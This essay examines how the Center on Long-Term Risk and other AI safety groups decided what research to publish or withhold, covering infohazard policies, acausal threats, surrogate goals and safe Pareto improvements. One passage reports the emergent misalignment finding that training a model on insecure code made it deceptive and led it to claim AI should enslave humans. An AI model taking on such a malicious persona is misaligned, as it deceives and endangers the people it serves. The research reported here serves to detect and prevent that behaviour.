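CLR changed direction in 2025. Mia Taylor and Tristan Cook, who had just taken over from Clifton as its leaders, announced in *2025 Plans* that most of its research would go into an "externally legible empirical agenda" using language models (Taylor and Cook, 2025). They argued that many promising ways of reducing s-risks depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and other safety researchers, and that CLR needed expertise and a reputation among them. They didn't say that CLR had changed its mind about the danger of making s-risks salient.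 The new agenda gave CLR more to publish but did not in itself release any of its older work.

The agenda came to focus on model personas, the characters that language models take on during training. CLR researchers helped write the first paper on emergent misalignment, which found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it deceptive and lead it to claim that AI should enslave humans. In some models, up to half of the answers to certain questions were misaligned. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature*. CLR studied this partly because it considers malicious personas especially worrying for s-risks. The paper described a fairly simple way to make a model malicious, so CLR was willing to help publish a finding that someone could misuse, at least when it also helped developers recognise a problem. CLR later led work on inoculation prompting, a remedy in which developers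 deliberately ask for the bad trait during training so that the model is less likely to show it afterwards.

CLR's *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025) also reported unpublished research on training conditions that might make a model spiteful, including whether learning to play zero-sum games has this effect. This bears on extortion because an AI that liked to see others lose would have less reason not to carry out its threats. CLR described the research as "not yet published", which suggests that it meant to publish it. It also wrote that much of its research on "strategic readiness" remained non-public. This research concerns when an attempt to reduce s-risks would help and when it might backfire. CLR gave no reason for keeping it private, but said that it had mainly supported the two agendas on personas and safe Pareto improvements. CLR also published a memo summarising part of it.

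In 2026, CLR published agendas for both programmes. Its research page lists 14 outputs for the year, nine on personas and five on safe Pareto improvements. Four of those five are explanatory posts or guides that accompany the agenda. One is a guide to testing whether language models reason in ways that would undermine safe Pareto improvements, and in it CLR offers to invite collaborators to a private code repository. CLR therefore still shares some material only with people it has chosen, but it now tells the public that the material exists and how to ask for it.

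CLR does not seem to have announced any change in its publication policy between the 2022 footnote and October 2026. It also does not seem to have ever published criteria for what to withhold or a procedure for deciding. The reviews show that CLR publishes more than it did in 2019, but not whether it would now release a document that it withheld then.

### Acausal threats and simulation-based extortion

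CLR worked on acausal conflict. In its review of 2020, CLR wrote that some of the interventions it was considering "primarily address acausal conflict", while others addressed ordinary conflict. It did not describe the interventions or say how many there were. In 2022, Cooper planned to assess how important acausal interactions were for people trying to reduce s-risks.

The best-documented piece of unpublished acausal work is a manual for the people who will oversee advanced AI systems. Clifton said in 2023 that it would advise them on how to stop these systems from locking in catastrophic bargaining policies. It would recommend safe Pareto improvements and leaving difficult bargaining questions to wiser successors. CLR planned to draft this advice over the following few months with help from outside researchers. By the end of 2025, CLR was describing its earlier internal work on the manual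 as work on "preventing high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade". It had condensed parts of this work for collaborators in what it called the acausal safety community, and had published a post on how AI systems might need to be wiser to avoid such mistakes.

Giving in to an acausal threat or making one could be one of these mistakes. CLR did not say whether the manual covers either. It also did not say whether the rest remains internal because it is sensitive, unfinished or of interest to only a few people.

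There may also be little public detail partly because little was ever worked out. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Foundation's review asked which s-risks it had in mind, the foundation's representative agreed that they mostly involved artificial minds, but found it hard to think about future technologies and agents in enough detail. The foundation preferred measures that might help in many scenarios, such as research on peaceful bargaining, to dwelling on specific ones. It may therefore never have written a detailed catalogue of threats. The reply dates from around 2020, though, and CLR may have written more since.

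CLR's annual reviews from 2019 to 2025 do not mention simulation-based extortion, either as a subject CLR studied or as one it kept private. CLR may have discussed it under a broader heading such as strategic threats, but the reviews do not show that CLR produced a document on the subject or withheld one because it was dangerous.

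## How other groups decided what to publish

CLR does not seem to have published a rule for deciding what to withhold, but two other AI safety organisations have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, announced its policy in 2018, and the company Conjecture published one in 2022. Both mainly feared helping developers build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

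### Nondisclosure by default at MIRI

In *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018), MIRI said it would keep most of its own results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. This policy reversed the common presumption, noted by Bostrom, in favour of spreading knowledge.

MIRI described its research as "deconfusion", which meant finding concepts clear enough for people to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. It could not tell in advance what else those concepts would make possible. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper bound in place of each number. This tracks errors but doesn't speed up calculations, so MIRI would want to share a similar discovery about AI as widely as possible. Other concepts might resemble probability theory,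 which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Publishing such an insight could speed up the development of dangerous AI, and MIRI might need years to learn what it had led to. MIRI therefore favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

Several of MIRI's other reasons for withholding research would have applied even to harmless work. MIRI was in a hurry, explaining ideas to outsiders took time, and it thought few people would benefit from half-formed ones. Its researchers had also been avoiding some lines of thought because they hadn't yet checked whether the results could be misused. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues at once and assess its dangers only before a wider release. MIRI admitted that some of its fears had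 turned out to be "paranoid or silly", but thought that postponing the assessment still helped. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impression.

MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit and assess researchers, and MIRI would get less outside feedback and have less to show donors. It hoped to offset some of the recruitment problem and was not very worried about slowing down other people's research, but it expected to face most of the other drawbacks in full. It said these drawbacks were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier, when it needed money and outreach more.

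### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) classed projects as secret, private or public. Staff could share secret projects only with named individuals, private ones only with members of certain groups, such as another safety organisation, and public ones with anyone. Each secret or private project had a document listing who knew about it. Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and the company's "infohazard coordinator", who had access to everything, would normally agree.

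At Conjecture, a secret project could become private only if every member and the coordinator agreed. Making a project public required the agreement of every member and the approval of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and three other AI safety researchers as the trusted outsiders.

The company kept projects secret even from most of its own staff because a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 74%.

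Conjecture's policy gave five examples of hazardous disclosures, all about training neural networks faster. One, an attention hazard, was revealing to outsiders the company's interest in a technique that others had already published. Apart from these examples, the policy offered little help in telling a hazardous idea from a safe one. Conjecture planned to write better guidelines after a trial of some months.

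Under the policy, staff who were asked directly should admit that the company kept some things secret and explain why. But Conjecture advised them that it was usually safer to talk about other work and avoid implying that hazards existed. Conjecture published the policy itself, partly so that outsiders could hold the company to account, and they could therefore criticise its procedure without seeing the information it withheld.

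### Whether acausal threats were a reason

MIRI did not give acausal threats as a reason for its policy. The nearest thing to evidence is a remark by Anna Salamon, a board member, quoted in MIRI's announcement. She said that the organisation had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that a theory of reasoning about mathematical uncertainty "wasn't dangerous" before releasing it, and had done something similar with timeless decision theory. Timeless decision theory was a forerunner of functional decision theory, so it bears on acausal reasoning, but Salamon did not say what danger MIRI had looked for. MIRI went on to publish work on functional decision theory, and listed it among its achievements in the same announcement.

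Conjecture limited its policy to information that could advance AI capabilities. The policy did list functional decision theory as a consideration, with the advice "Don't mess it up for everyone." This advice probably meant that staff who reasoned alike should each act as if choosing for all of them, and it has no evident connection with threats. Yudkowsky, who had banned Roko's argument from LessWrong, worked at MIRI and was a possible reviewer for Conjecture, but this does not show that either organisation wrote its policy with that argument in mind.

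The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which Tobias Baumann co-founded, is closer to CLR in subject, since it also works on s-risks. It does not appear to have published a policy on information hazards. In its 2022 fundraiser, CRS told donors that it was "fully transparent about our values and our strategy", and its *Strategic Plan* commits it to open-ended research that is honest about uncertainty. CRS also says its outputs include free books and essays. It could still have withheld particular documents while being open about its strategy.

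The policies of MIRI and Conjecture are useful models, but they are not evidence that either group considered acausal research dangerous. They also address a different kind of hazard. A developer can try a technique to see whether it trains networks faster, and many companies would use it immediately if it did. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an idea about acausal threats would lead to a threat, so a group that adopted Conjecture's procedure for such ideas would have more trouble deciding when to release anything.

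### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

Several groups may be able to publish the same idea but disagree about whether it is safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that letting each group act on its own judgement leads to too many releases, even if every group is unbiased and cares only about the common good.

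If each of *N* groups has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful idea safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With five groups and a 10% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Giving each group a veto creates the opposite problem. If each of the five groups has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless idea dangerous, then by the same calculation they suppress it 41% of the time. The table compares these rules with two others that Bostrom and colleagues discuss, assuming a 10% chance of error in each direction.

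| Who decides | Harmful idea released | Harmless idea suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Any group can publish alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| Every group has a veto | 0.001% | 41% |
| One chosen group decides | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Majority voting does so well only because the errors are independent. If all five groups relied on the same argument, they would be right or wrong together, and every rule in the table would have a 10% error rate. Researchers on acausal threats are few and often know one another, so their errors are probably somewhat correlated.

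The chance of release also depends on the size of the harm. In the model used by Bostrom and colleagues, each group's estimate of the value of publishing contains a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, at least one of five groups acting independently releases the idea about 58% of the time. If it is −2, this happens only about 11% of the time, because a group must make a bigger mistake to think publishing is beneficial. The unilateralist's curse is therefore strongest when the harm is small compared with the groups' uncertainty. Uncertainty about acausal threats is very large, so the curse can be strong even if the harm is large too.

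Groups can reduce the problem by sharing their reasons, but this may require circulating the information they are worried about. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a group can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. It should assume that it is the most optimistic group and estimate the value of publishing on that assumption, because its decision only makes a difference in that case. In their model, if ideas are good or bad equally often, each of two groups should publish only when its estimate of the value exceeds 0.54. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1.

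The commenter who criticised Critch for publishing *Acausal normalcy* and the respondent who criticised Woods both cited the danger of acting unilaterally. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the objection that mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good by defying their peers. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that successful acts of defiance may simply be more memorable than harmful ones, but they accept that more deference makes things worse in a group already biased against acting alone. This may be true of research on s-risks, because many of the people involved already favour caution, though nobody has measured the bias.

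Under Conjecture's procedure, a secret project can become private only if all its members and the coordinator agree. If a project has five members, and each of the six people independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, a harmless project stays secret about 47% of the time. They can discuss the matter and try again, which should lower this figure, but the procedure still protects much better against releasing something harmful than against hiding something harmless.

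### The debate over the default

*Informational hazards and the cost effectiveness of open*, an essay about catastrophic risks in general, recommended discussing strategy in public and withholding only dangerous technical details. It defined a public statement's value as the increase in the chance of survival from better preparation, minus the extra risk from informing people who might do harm. It argued that public discussion brings funding, lets more scientists examine a risk, and allows comparison between risks, which is impossible if a different closed group studies each one.

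The essay also argued that a dangerous idea is often less novel than it seems. If someone without technical expertise came up with it in a day, experts have probably already thought of it, and someone less interested in prevention may soon suggest it. The author reported that friends had twice independently come up with ideas similar to Roko's. This is an anecdote, but it supports the view that hiding the basic argument for an acausal threat would achieve little. It is less relevant to a more elaborate argument that took specialists years to develop.

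A respondent who works on biological risks disagreed with the default. He denied that technical details can be neatly separated from general ideas, because the hardest step may be seeing that something could be misused. He also thought it unsafe to publish an idea just because a clever adversary could work it out, since most criminals and terrorists are not masterminds and may pick up ideas they would never have had on their own. He recommended telling the people best placed to reduce a risk before telling everyone, because this has most of the benefits of publication and much less of the danger.

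Like the respondent who criticised Woods, he pointed out that publication is hard to undo. This is a good reason to wait when the danger is unclear, but the effects of silence can be irreversible too. Another commenter argued that if someone had foreseen hacking early enough and persuaded people to use more secure programming languages, the world would not now depend on so much insecure code. Something similar could happen if developers built AI systems with a poor policy for responding to threats because they had never read a warning about it.

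The biological comparison is weaker on whom to tell. The respondent said that the people who matter in biosecurity are usually few and known, such as certain academics and government officials. For acausal threats, they might include AI developers, decision theorists and the people who will oversee future AI systems, some of whom do not yet have the job. There is also less agreement that the danger exists, so a group that told only people who could act on it might leave out those best able to find a flaw in the argument.

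### Between publication and silence

The simplest compromise is to circulate a document privately, as CLR has done. This keeps it from most potential threateners and out of most training data, while the writer still gets comments. But each new reader adds a risk of leaks. Conjecture advised staff to use its "private" level sparingly because a group's boundaries are hard to define, and warned that a shared Google Doc can preserve deleted passages in its editing history. People left out may continue their work without advice. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish warn that discussion may move to unregulated forums, where well-meaning people spread dangerous ideas out of ignorance.

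Confidential outside review protects better against errors that everyone inside a group shares. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, proposed that researchers assess a project's hazards before approval, early in the work, and at the end. They would rate the probability and impact of misuse on a five-point scale, which places the project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Managers and an independent review body could then let the project proceed, limit publication of its methods or data, or in rare cases stop it.

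The Meselson Center found that existing American review processes were so slow and opaque that little biosecurity research went through them. Reviewers also need some basis for scoring the risk. In biosecurity they can point to al-Qaeda, whose deputy leader began an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications, although the group never carried out the large-scale attack it had planned. Nobody seems to have documented a case in which reading about acausal threats led someone to make one. Reviewers could still check whether an argument was sound and whether it was already public, but they would mostly be guessing how likely it was to cause harm. The reviewers might also have to come from the same small circle as the writers, since few other people know the subject.

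Another option is to publish defences without the details of the threats. The respondent in the debate about defaults roughly does this. For example, he asks how disease surveillance could be improved rather than how someone might make a pathogen hard to detect. Research on surrogate goals shows that this is feasible for extortion, because its tests need only ordinary threats. Developers get something they can use, while a potential threatener learns little. However, readers cannot check whether the defence would work against the threat that prompted it. A defence can also reveal the threat or help someone find a way around the defence. An acausal threat consists almost entirely of an argument, so removing the dangerous part may leave little to publish.

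Delaying release gives a group time to learn where an idea leads. MIRI valued being able to decide later, once it knew more, which findings to share and with whom. It conceded that delay leaves others less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it. The risk of a leak also accumulates over time. A document with a 1% chance of leaking each month has about an 89% chance of staying secret for one year, but only a 30% chance of staying secret for ten.

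In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker and waits for a fix before publishing, which gives the delay a natural end. No comparable fix for acausal threats is in sight, so a group that waits for one may never publish. It could instead set a date to reconsider, but it would then have to decide without knowing whether the danger had passed.

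## Effects on outside scrutiny and later research

Withholding research also keeps it from people who might find its mistakes. CLR's annual reviews describe its attempts to get outside criticism and how well it thought they had gone. The later history of two of its ideas, surrogate goals and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), gives some evidence of what publication changed.

### Who checked the research

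In its review of 2021, CLR wrote that it lacked systematic evaluation of its research, "especially from external peers", and that this was not ideal. It had planned to fix this that year but didn't have the staff. It also thought the problem was hard to solve because its priorities were so idiosyncratic. CLR did survey the people who came to its events, which gave it more feedback on its fellowships than on the quality of its research.

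A year later, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported that it got feedback by submitting papers to journals and conferences and by asking outside researchers to comment on drafts. Conferences choose their own reviewers, who can reject a paper. AAAI, a major AI conference, accepted DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper on conditional commitments. But reviewers of a game theory paper mostly check whether the theorems are correct and interesting. They have little reason to ask whether conflict between AI systems is likely to cause enormous suffering, though CLR's choice of subject depends on that judgement. People who comment on drafts can consider that question, but CLR chose them, and they saw only what it sent.

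According to CLR, the advice it received from alignment researchers in 2022 either encouraged its existing work or led it to shift attention to areas it had since adopted. CLR may have listened well, but it did not describe any advice it had rejected, so an outsider can't tell how much disagreement there was.

Published work received uneven attention. Tristan Cook modelled how likely a civilisation from Earth is to encounter aliens, mainly to help CLR set its priorities, and posted the model publicly. It drew a lot of discussion on two forums, and a researcher who had published on extraterrestrial civilisations cited it. The economist Robin Hanson encouraged Cook to publish it academically. In the same year CLR posted the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which was much closer to the organisation's main subject. By CLR's account the series "didn't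 get much engagement", although outside researchers had liked the drafts. Publication therefore doesn't guarantee scrutiny, and in this case the approval of invited readers didn't predict public interest.

### What donors could learn

Donors had to decide whether to fund research that they mostly could not read. One donor, who began publishing long annual reviews of AI safety charities in 2016, judged each charity mainly by comparing its public research with its budget. The 2020 review summarised three CLR publications and put its spending at about $1.1 million. The 2021 review summarised five, including Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper on safe Pareto improvements. The donor called CLR's focus on suffering "quite misguided" but thought that CLR approached it thoughtfully. In 2020 the donor gave to other groups. Secrecy may not have affected that choice, since the donor did not mention CLR's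 unpublished work in the entries on CLR.

Both comparisons did discuss secret research in general. The reviewer accepted that researchers should not publish safety work that could do harm, but pointed out that a group claiming to do valuable secret research might just be "slacking off". Donors who take such claims on trust may end up funding charlatans. If they refuse, they give researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous information. The reviewer offered no solution, and took the stricter position on MIRI, which by then had kept most of its results private for two years. The reviewer thought that MIRI seemed to have good people and that the little it released was strong, but could not support funding a large organisation for many years without tangible evidence. MIRI had predicted a drawback of this kind when it adopted its policy.

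Large funders depended less on public evidence because they can ask to see confidential documents, which someone giving a few hundred dollars usually can't do. In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and others, gave CLR about $1.2 million. It isn't known whether the fund asked to see confidential documents.

In its 2022 fundraiser, CLR quoted four people who it said had "a lot of context" on its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left CLR for OpenAI, wrote that the best thinking about s-risks and cooperation between AI systems happened there. Michael Aird, a former summer fellow, praised its culture and how it ran the fellowship. Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, said he had learnt a lot from its research and considered its focus areas the most important for reducing future suffering.

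Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, was more reserved. He wrote that CLR had seemed to him to "occasionally make small amounts of legible-to-me progress", and that he would have endorsed it more strongly if it had spent less effort on what he considered obvious dead ends. He was still glad that someone was doing this work, which he said nobody else was even trying to do, and he considered any progress in the area laudable.

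A donor learns less from the praise of readers a group selects than from the praise of independent reviewers. In an invented example, a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a group's research is strong. An independent reviewer praises strong research 80% of the time and weak research 30% of the time, so that reviewer's praise raises the probability that the research is strong to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. If the group instead picks a reader who already likes its approach, and who praises strong research 95% of the time and weak research 80% of the time, that reader's praise raises the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8), or about 54%. Praise from four independent reviewers would raise it to about 98%, compared with about 67% for four selected readers. Both figures assume that the four form their opinions separately, which is unlikely in a small field where people often talk to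 one another.

A selected reader's doubts carry more weight than their praise. If the friendly reader in the example declines to praise the work, the probability that it is strong falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2), or 20%. If an independent reviewer declines, it falls to about 22%. Soares's reservations therefore deserve at least as much attention as the warmer statements around them, and CLR deserves some credit for printing them. But Soares did not name the dead ends, so a donor could not check whether he was right.

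The example may give too little weight to praise from selected readers, since someone who has read the unpublished documents can be better at telling strong work from weak than a stranger who has seen only the public papers. But the donor still has to guess how well a selected reader judges, and the group's decision to choose that reader is little evidence of good judgment.

### From surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements

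Surrogate goals are the best example of what publication can do, because the public record shows people raising objections to the idea and then working on them. The idea stayed inside CLR for about a year before Baumann made it public in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which CLR reposted in February 2018. A surrogate goal can be meaningless in itself. For example, an agent might come to hate the existence of any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, so that a threatener could threaten to make one and nobody would suffer if it did. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, CLR's short history of the idea, says that Yudkowsky independently considered something similar, so the idea might well have become public without CLR.

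Baumann himself raised serious objections. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, he pointed out that the threatener and the target usually don't know exactly how attractive a threat against the surrogate goal is compared with one against the original goal. This matters because the surrogate goal must be at least as attractive a target as the original goal, or threateners will ignore it. It should also leave threats about as rewarding as before, which Baumann calls threatener-neutrality, since otherwise it may invite more of them.

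Private information can make it impossible to meet both conditions for every threatener. Suppose that a threatener gains 10 if the target complies and loses 1 by carrying out the threat if the target refuses, and that the target complies 20% of the time. A threat against either goal is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average. But suppose one threatener would lose 2 by carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal, perhaps because onlookers would ridicule it for building platinum spheres. The surrogate threat is worth only 0.4 to this threatener, so it goes back to threatening the original goal.

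The target could protect its original goal from this threatener by complying with surrogate threats 27% of the time, which makes them worth slightly more than 1.2 to the threatener. However, the target can't tell how much each threatener would lose by carrying out a threat. Someone who would lose 3 by carrying out either kind would previously have lost 0.4 on average by making a threat, and so made none. With 27% compliance, that person can expect to gain about 0.5 from a surrogate threat, and so has a reason to start making them.

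*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this difficulty quantitatively. It focuses on what the threatener privately knows about the drawbacks of carrying out each kind of threat, including damage to its reputation and the reactions of third parties. A companion paper, *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019), models a case in which each side is unsure about the other but knows how unsure the other is. Baumann treats credibility as a separate problem, which is that a threatener who doubts that the target really cares about a surrogate goal, such as one involving platinum spheres, will threaten something else.

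Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 paper extended the idea from adding a goal to changing a game so that nobody can end up worse off, whatever would have happened otherwise. Each player sends a representative to play for them, and can forbid it some options or give it different aims. Suppose that Alice's representative can threaten Bob's, and that Bob's can comply or refuse. The table shows Alice's and Bob's own payoffs, with Alice's first. In the modified game, the threat is aimed at a surrogate goal, and Bob has told his representative to treat it exactly as seriously as the original threat.

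| What the representatives do | Original game | Modified game |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threat, and Bob's representative complies | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| Threat, refusal, and Alice's representative carries it out | −1, −100 | −1, 0 |

Bob does better in the last row and nobody does worse in any row, so the modified game is a safe Pareto improvement regardless of how likely each row is. Bob would gain a great deal if the representatives fought half the time, and would neither gain nor lose if they never fought.

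The argument depends on the representatives behaving the same way in both games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, formalise this assumption. If two games differ only in how their actions are labelled, and neither contains an action that is always worse than another, then the outcome of one corresponds to the outcome of the other. If the outcomes of game A correspond to those of game B, and B's to those of game C, then one can compare A directly with C. A researcher can therefore move from a dangerous game to a safer one in several small steps, checking each separately.

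Outsiders could now criticise specific proposals. The donor who compared charities thought that Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed the people delegating were highly competent, and wondered whether such people would need representatives. They might, if AI representatives could negotiate much faster than people. A post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, formalised several objections, though its author said that most of them already appeared in the proposers' own writing. The author also stressed that surrogate goals are meant to make the result harmless when the two sides misjudge each other, not to make anyone more resistant to threats.

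This restriction is hard to keep to, as the table shows. Once carrying out the threat no longer harms Bob, he would rather refuse than pay 10. But if he lets his representative refuse more often, Alice loses 1 each time, and she will go back to threatening what he really cares about. The improvement lasts only while Bob's representative acts as though the threat could still harm him.

Later papers dropped some of the original assumptions. Oesterheld and Conitzer considered players who could not assign probabilities to how their representatives would play. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied players who can do this and who choose whatever they expect to be best, which raises the question of whether such players would want a safe Pareto improvement at all. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also widened the definition of a safe Pareto improvement to include any change in the players' strategies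 that is guaranteed to leave everyone at least as well off, not only changes to a representative's aims. Renegotiation, described earlier, is one such change.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept*, by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, examines commitments that others can verify after the fact. For instance, if Alice promises never to use a certain weapon, Bob may be able to see afterwards whether she kept her word, even if he could not read her code. Such commitments could matter a good deal if Leskelä is right that early AI systems will be too opaque to inspect.

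*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) took the idea beyond threats. Suppose someone can decide whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or receive $5 each. Which is better depends on how they would play Chicken, and game theory doesn't settle that because Chicken has several equilibria. The paper develops ways to show that one game's outcome is always better than another's without predicting which equilibrium the players would reach. People who design rules for others, such as auction rules, often face the same difficulty and could use the same methods. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) continues this line of research. Its references include the four papers on safe Pareto improvements described here and older work by economists and computer scientists on changing games, such as a 2017 paper on disarmament that Conitzer co-wrote.

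The first tests on language models followed in 2026. The experiments on surrogate goals described earlier compared four ways of getting a model to react to a threat to burn money as it would to an ordinary threat. Training the model further or adding software around it worked better than instructing it in a prompt. The added software worked best overall when the researchers also considered side effects on the model's other behaviour.

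Safe Pareto improvements are now one of CLR's two research streams, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. According to DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda, their main attraction is that they make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring the two sides to agree on what is fair. That would avoid the clash Kokotajlo described, in which two AI systems commit to different standards of fairness. But DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might lock in commitments that rule out such improvements, or might undermine the other side's incentive to accept them.

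CLR followed the agenda with a post on why an agent might prefer to opt out. Agents might make higher demands once conflict becomes less harmful, as Bob is tempted to do in the table. Opting out might also signal aggressiveness and so win concessions. And where several improvements are possible, the two sides may disagree about which to adopt. Another post argued that common ways of thinking about bargaining are confused, especially the assumption that agents play an equilibrium. Much of the earlier literature relies on that assumption, including DiGiovanni and Clifton's own theorem about conditional commitments, so CLR was publicly questioning a framework it had used itself. CLR has since published its plans for 2027 and intends to keep asking experts for feedback on them.

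This line of research has been productive but has attracted few outsiders. Most of those known to have developed it have ties to CLR. Oesterheld, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé all worked there, Baumann published on its blog and later joined its board, and Sauerberg was one of its summer fellows. Conitzer is the main exception. The more public events involve the same people. For example, Sauerberg was the speaker when the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) featured safe Pareto improvements at a March seminar with discussants. The clearest benefits of publication were that conference reviewers checked the proofs and critics could specify where they thought the idea would fail.

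Even work that was published could take years to appear. CLR noted in 2022 that much of the thinking behind the 2021 paper dated from before 2019.

### What became of the work on ECL

ECL was public early too. Oesterheld published his long paper on it in 2017, when CLR called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality. For a while CLR was willing to release quite rough work on the subject. One commentary on CLR's blog began with a warning that it was written "for internal discussions only" and was "half-baked and unpolished".

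By 2022 more of the work on ECL remained in drafts. Emery Cooper was studying what ECL implied for AI design and for which causes altruists should work on. She had to work out how to combine the values of agents across the universe into a single goal, under different views about decision theory and about how to reason from one's own existence. Kokotajlo had built a model of ECL and identified the main questions that determine how much it should affect decisions, but his document *ECL Big Deal?* was still unpublished when he left. Some outsiders did hear about this work, as CLR reported fruitful conversations about it with people at Open Philanthropy and MIRI.

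Cooper planned to finish writing up her research in 2023 and to add some general posts, including one on common confusions. That post was evidently needed, since CLR had to explain in a footnote to the same review that the word "evidential" was potentially misleading, because the argument works under many decision theories, not just evidential decision theory. Kokotajlo, though no longer employed by CLR, planned to organise a research retreat on ECL in early 2023.

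CLR's list of its research, which now runs to 2026, contains little of this. It has no paper on ECL by Kokotajlo and no recognisable version of the posts Cooper had planned, though Kokotajlo and Cooper may have published or shared the material elsewhere. The list does include Johannes Treutlein's 2023 paper, which treats ECL as a bargaining problem, and a sceptical post from 2024.

Treutlein's paper gave other researchers something definite to build on. As listed in CLR's *Publications*, it is the main formal work on the subject since Oesterheld's. It uses dependency equilibria, in which each player chooses the act that is best given what choosing it would imply about the others. In the twins' prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation qualifies because each twin expects the other to do whatever he does. According to its abstract, Treutlein showed that the Nash bargaining solution can be an equilibrium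 of this kind, and he argued against compromising simply by putting everyone's values on a common scale and adding them up. He also set out open technical and philosophical questions.

The 2024 post described earlier expresses doubt that ECL gives people much reason to change what they do. Judging by CLR's description, Kokotajlo's draft also dealt with how much ECL matters in practice. Outsiders can read the post but not the draft, so they cannot tell whether Kokotajlo had already answered the post's sceptical argument or reached the same conclusion. Withholding research can make public debate lopsided even if nobody intends it to.

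CLR published surrogate goals and ECL within about a year of each other, and surrogate goals had been private for their first year, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of withholding an idea. They also differ in ways unrelated to secrecy. Safe Pareto improvements lead to theorems that a conference on multi-agent systems can review. ECL raises questions about how many similar agents exist, what they value, and whether one person's choice is evidence about theirs, and few journals or conferences specialise in such questions.

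Cooper's other work supports this explanation. In 2022 she and Oesterheld were extending his results on programs that simulate each other to games with more than two players. That work seems to have become the 2024 paper on simulation-based program equilibria mentioned earlier. If so, she finished a mathematical paper while her writing on ECL stayed in drafts, and the difference in subject may have mattered more than any worry about harm. CLR described the ECL material as ideas "to be written up".

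### The cost to newcomers

The downside of caution is clearest for people who wanted to join the field, because CLR attributed its limited outreach to its care in communicating about s-risks. It relied largely on individual conversations instead. It held over 70 calls and meetings in 2021 and over 150 in 2022, but described its community's growth as modest in both years. It expected growth to stay at this low rate unless it found a way to do mass outreach, at least to people already involved in effective altruism.

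Each of these conversations takes fairly little time. At two hours each, 150 of them would take one person less than two months of full-time work. CLR guessed that one in every 15 to 30 of those it held in 2022 might have reached a really valuable person. The greater harm is to people who never have the conversation. A game theorist with no friends in effective altruism may not know that CLR exists, but might notice a mistake that every insider has missed.

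People who were admitted rated the programmes highly. Participants in the 2022 introductory fellowship gave it an average of 8 out of 10, and summer fellows rated their likelihood of recommending their programme to a similar friend at 9.5. Some went on to do important work, including Sauerberg and Mia Taylor, a 2022 summer fellow who was helping to lead CLR by 2025. But the programmes were small. About 30 people attended CLR's introductory seminars in 2021, and only 14 took part in the fellowships that replaced them in 2022. Nine people held summer fellowships that year, and 33 attended a retreat.

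Caution was only part of the reason newcomers lacked resources. CLR wanted to provide reading lists, a career guide, introductory articles and a database of research, but said that limited staff capacity had held it back. Its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, published in September 2023, suggests that it had no objection to explaining the basics in public. In its review of 2021, it had also considered podcast appearances, forum posts and public talks, once it had reconsidered its communication strategy.

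### Other reasons for slow progress

CLR was also small and unsettled enough that it would have had trouble finishing papers even if it had no worries about publishing them. It had about 14 full-time equivalent staff at the end of 2021, including people who ran events, advised on grants and managed the office. In 2022, seven people worked in the group that studied conflict between AI systems. Three others worked on topics ranging from ECL to alien civilisations, and one of them left during the year. CLR then had a funding shortfall and later a change of leadership, which led it to call 2025 a year of significant transition (CLR 2025).

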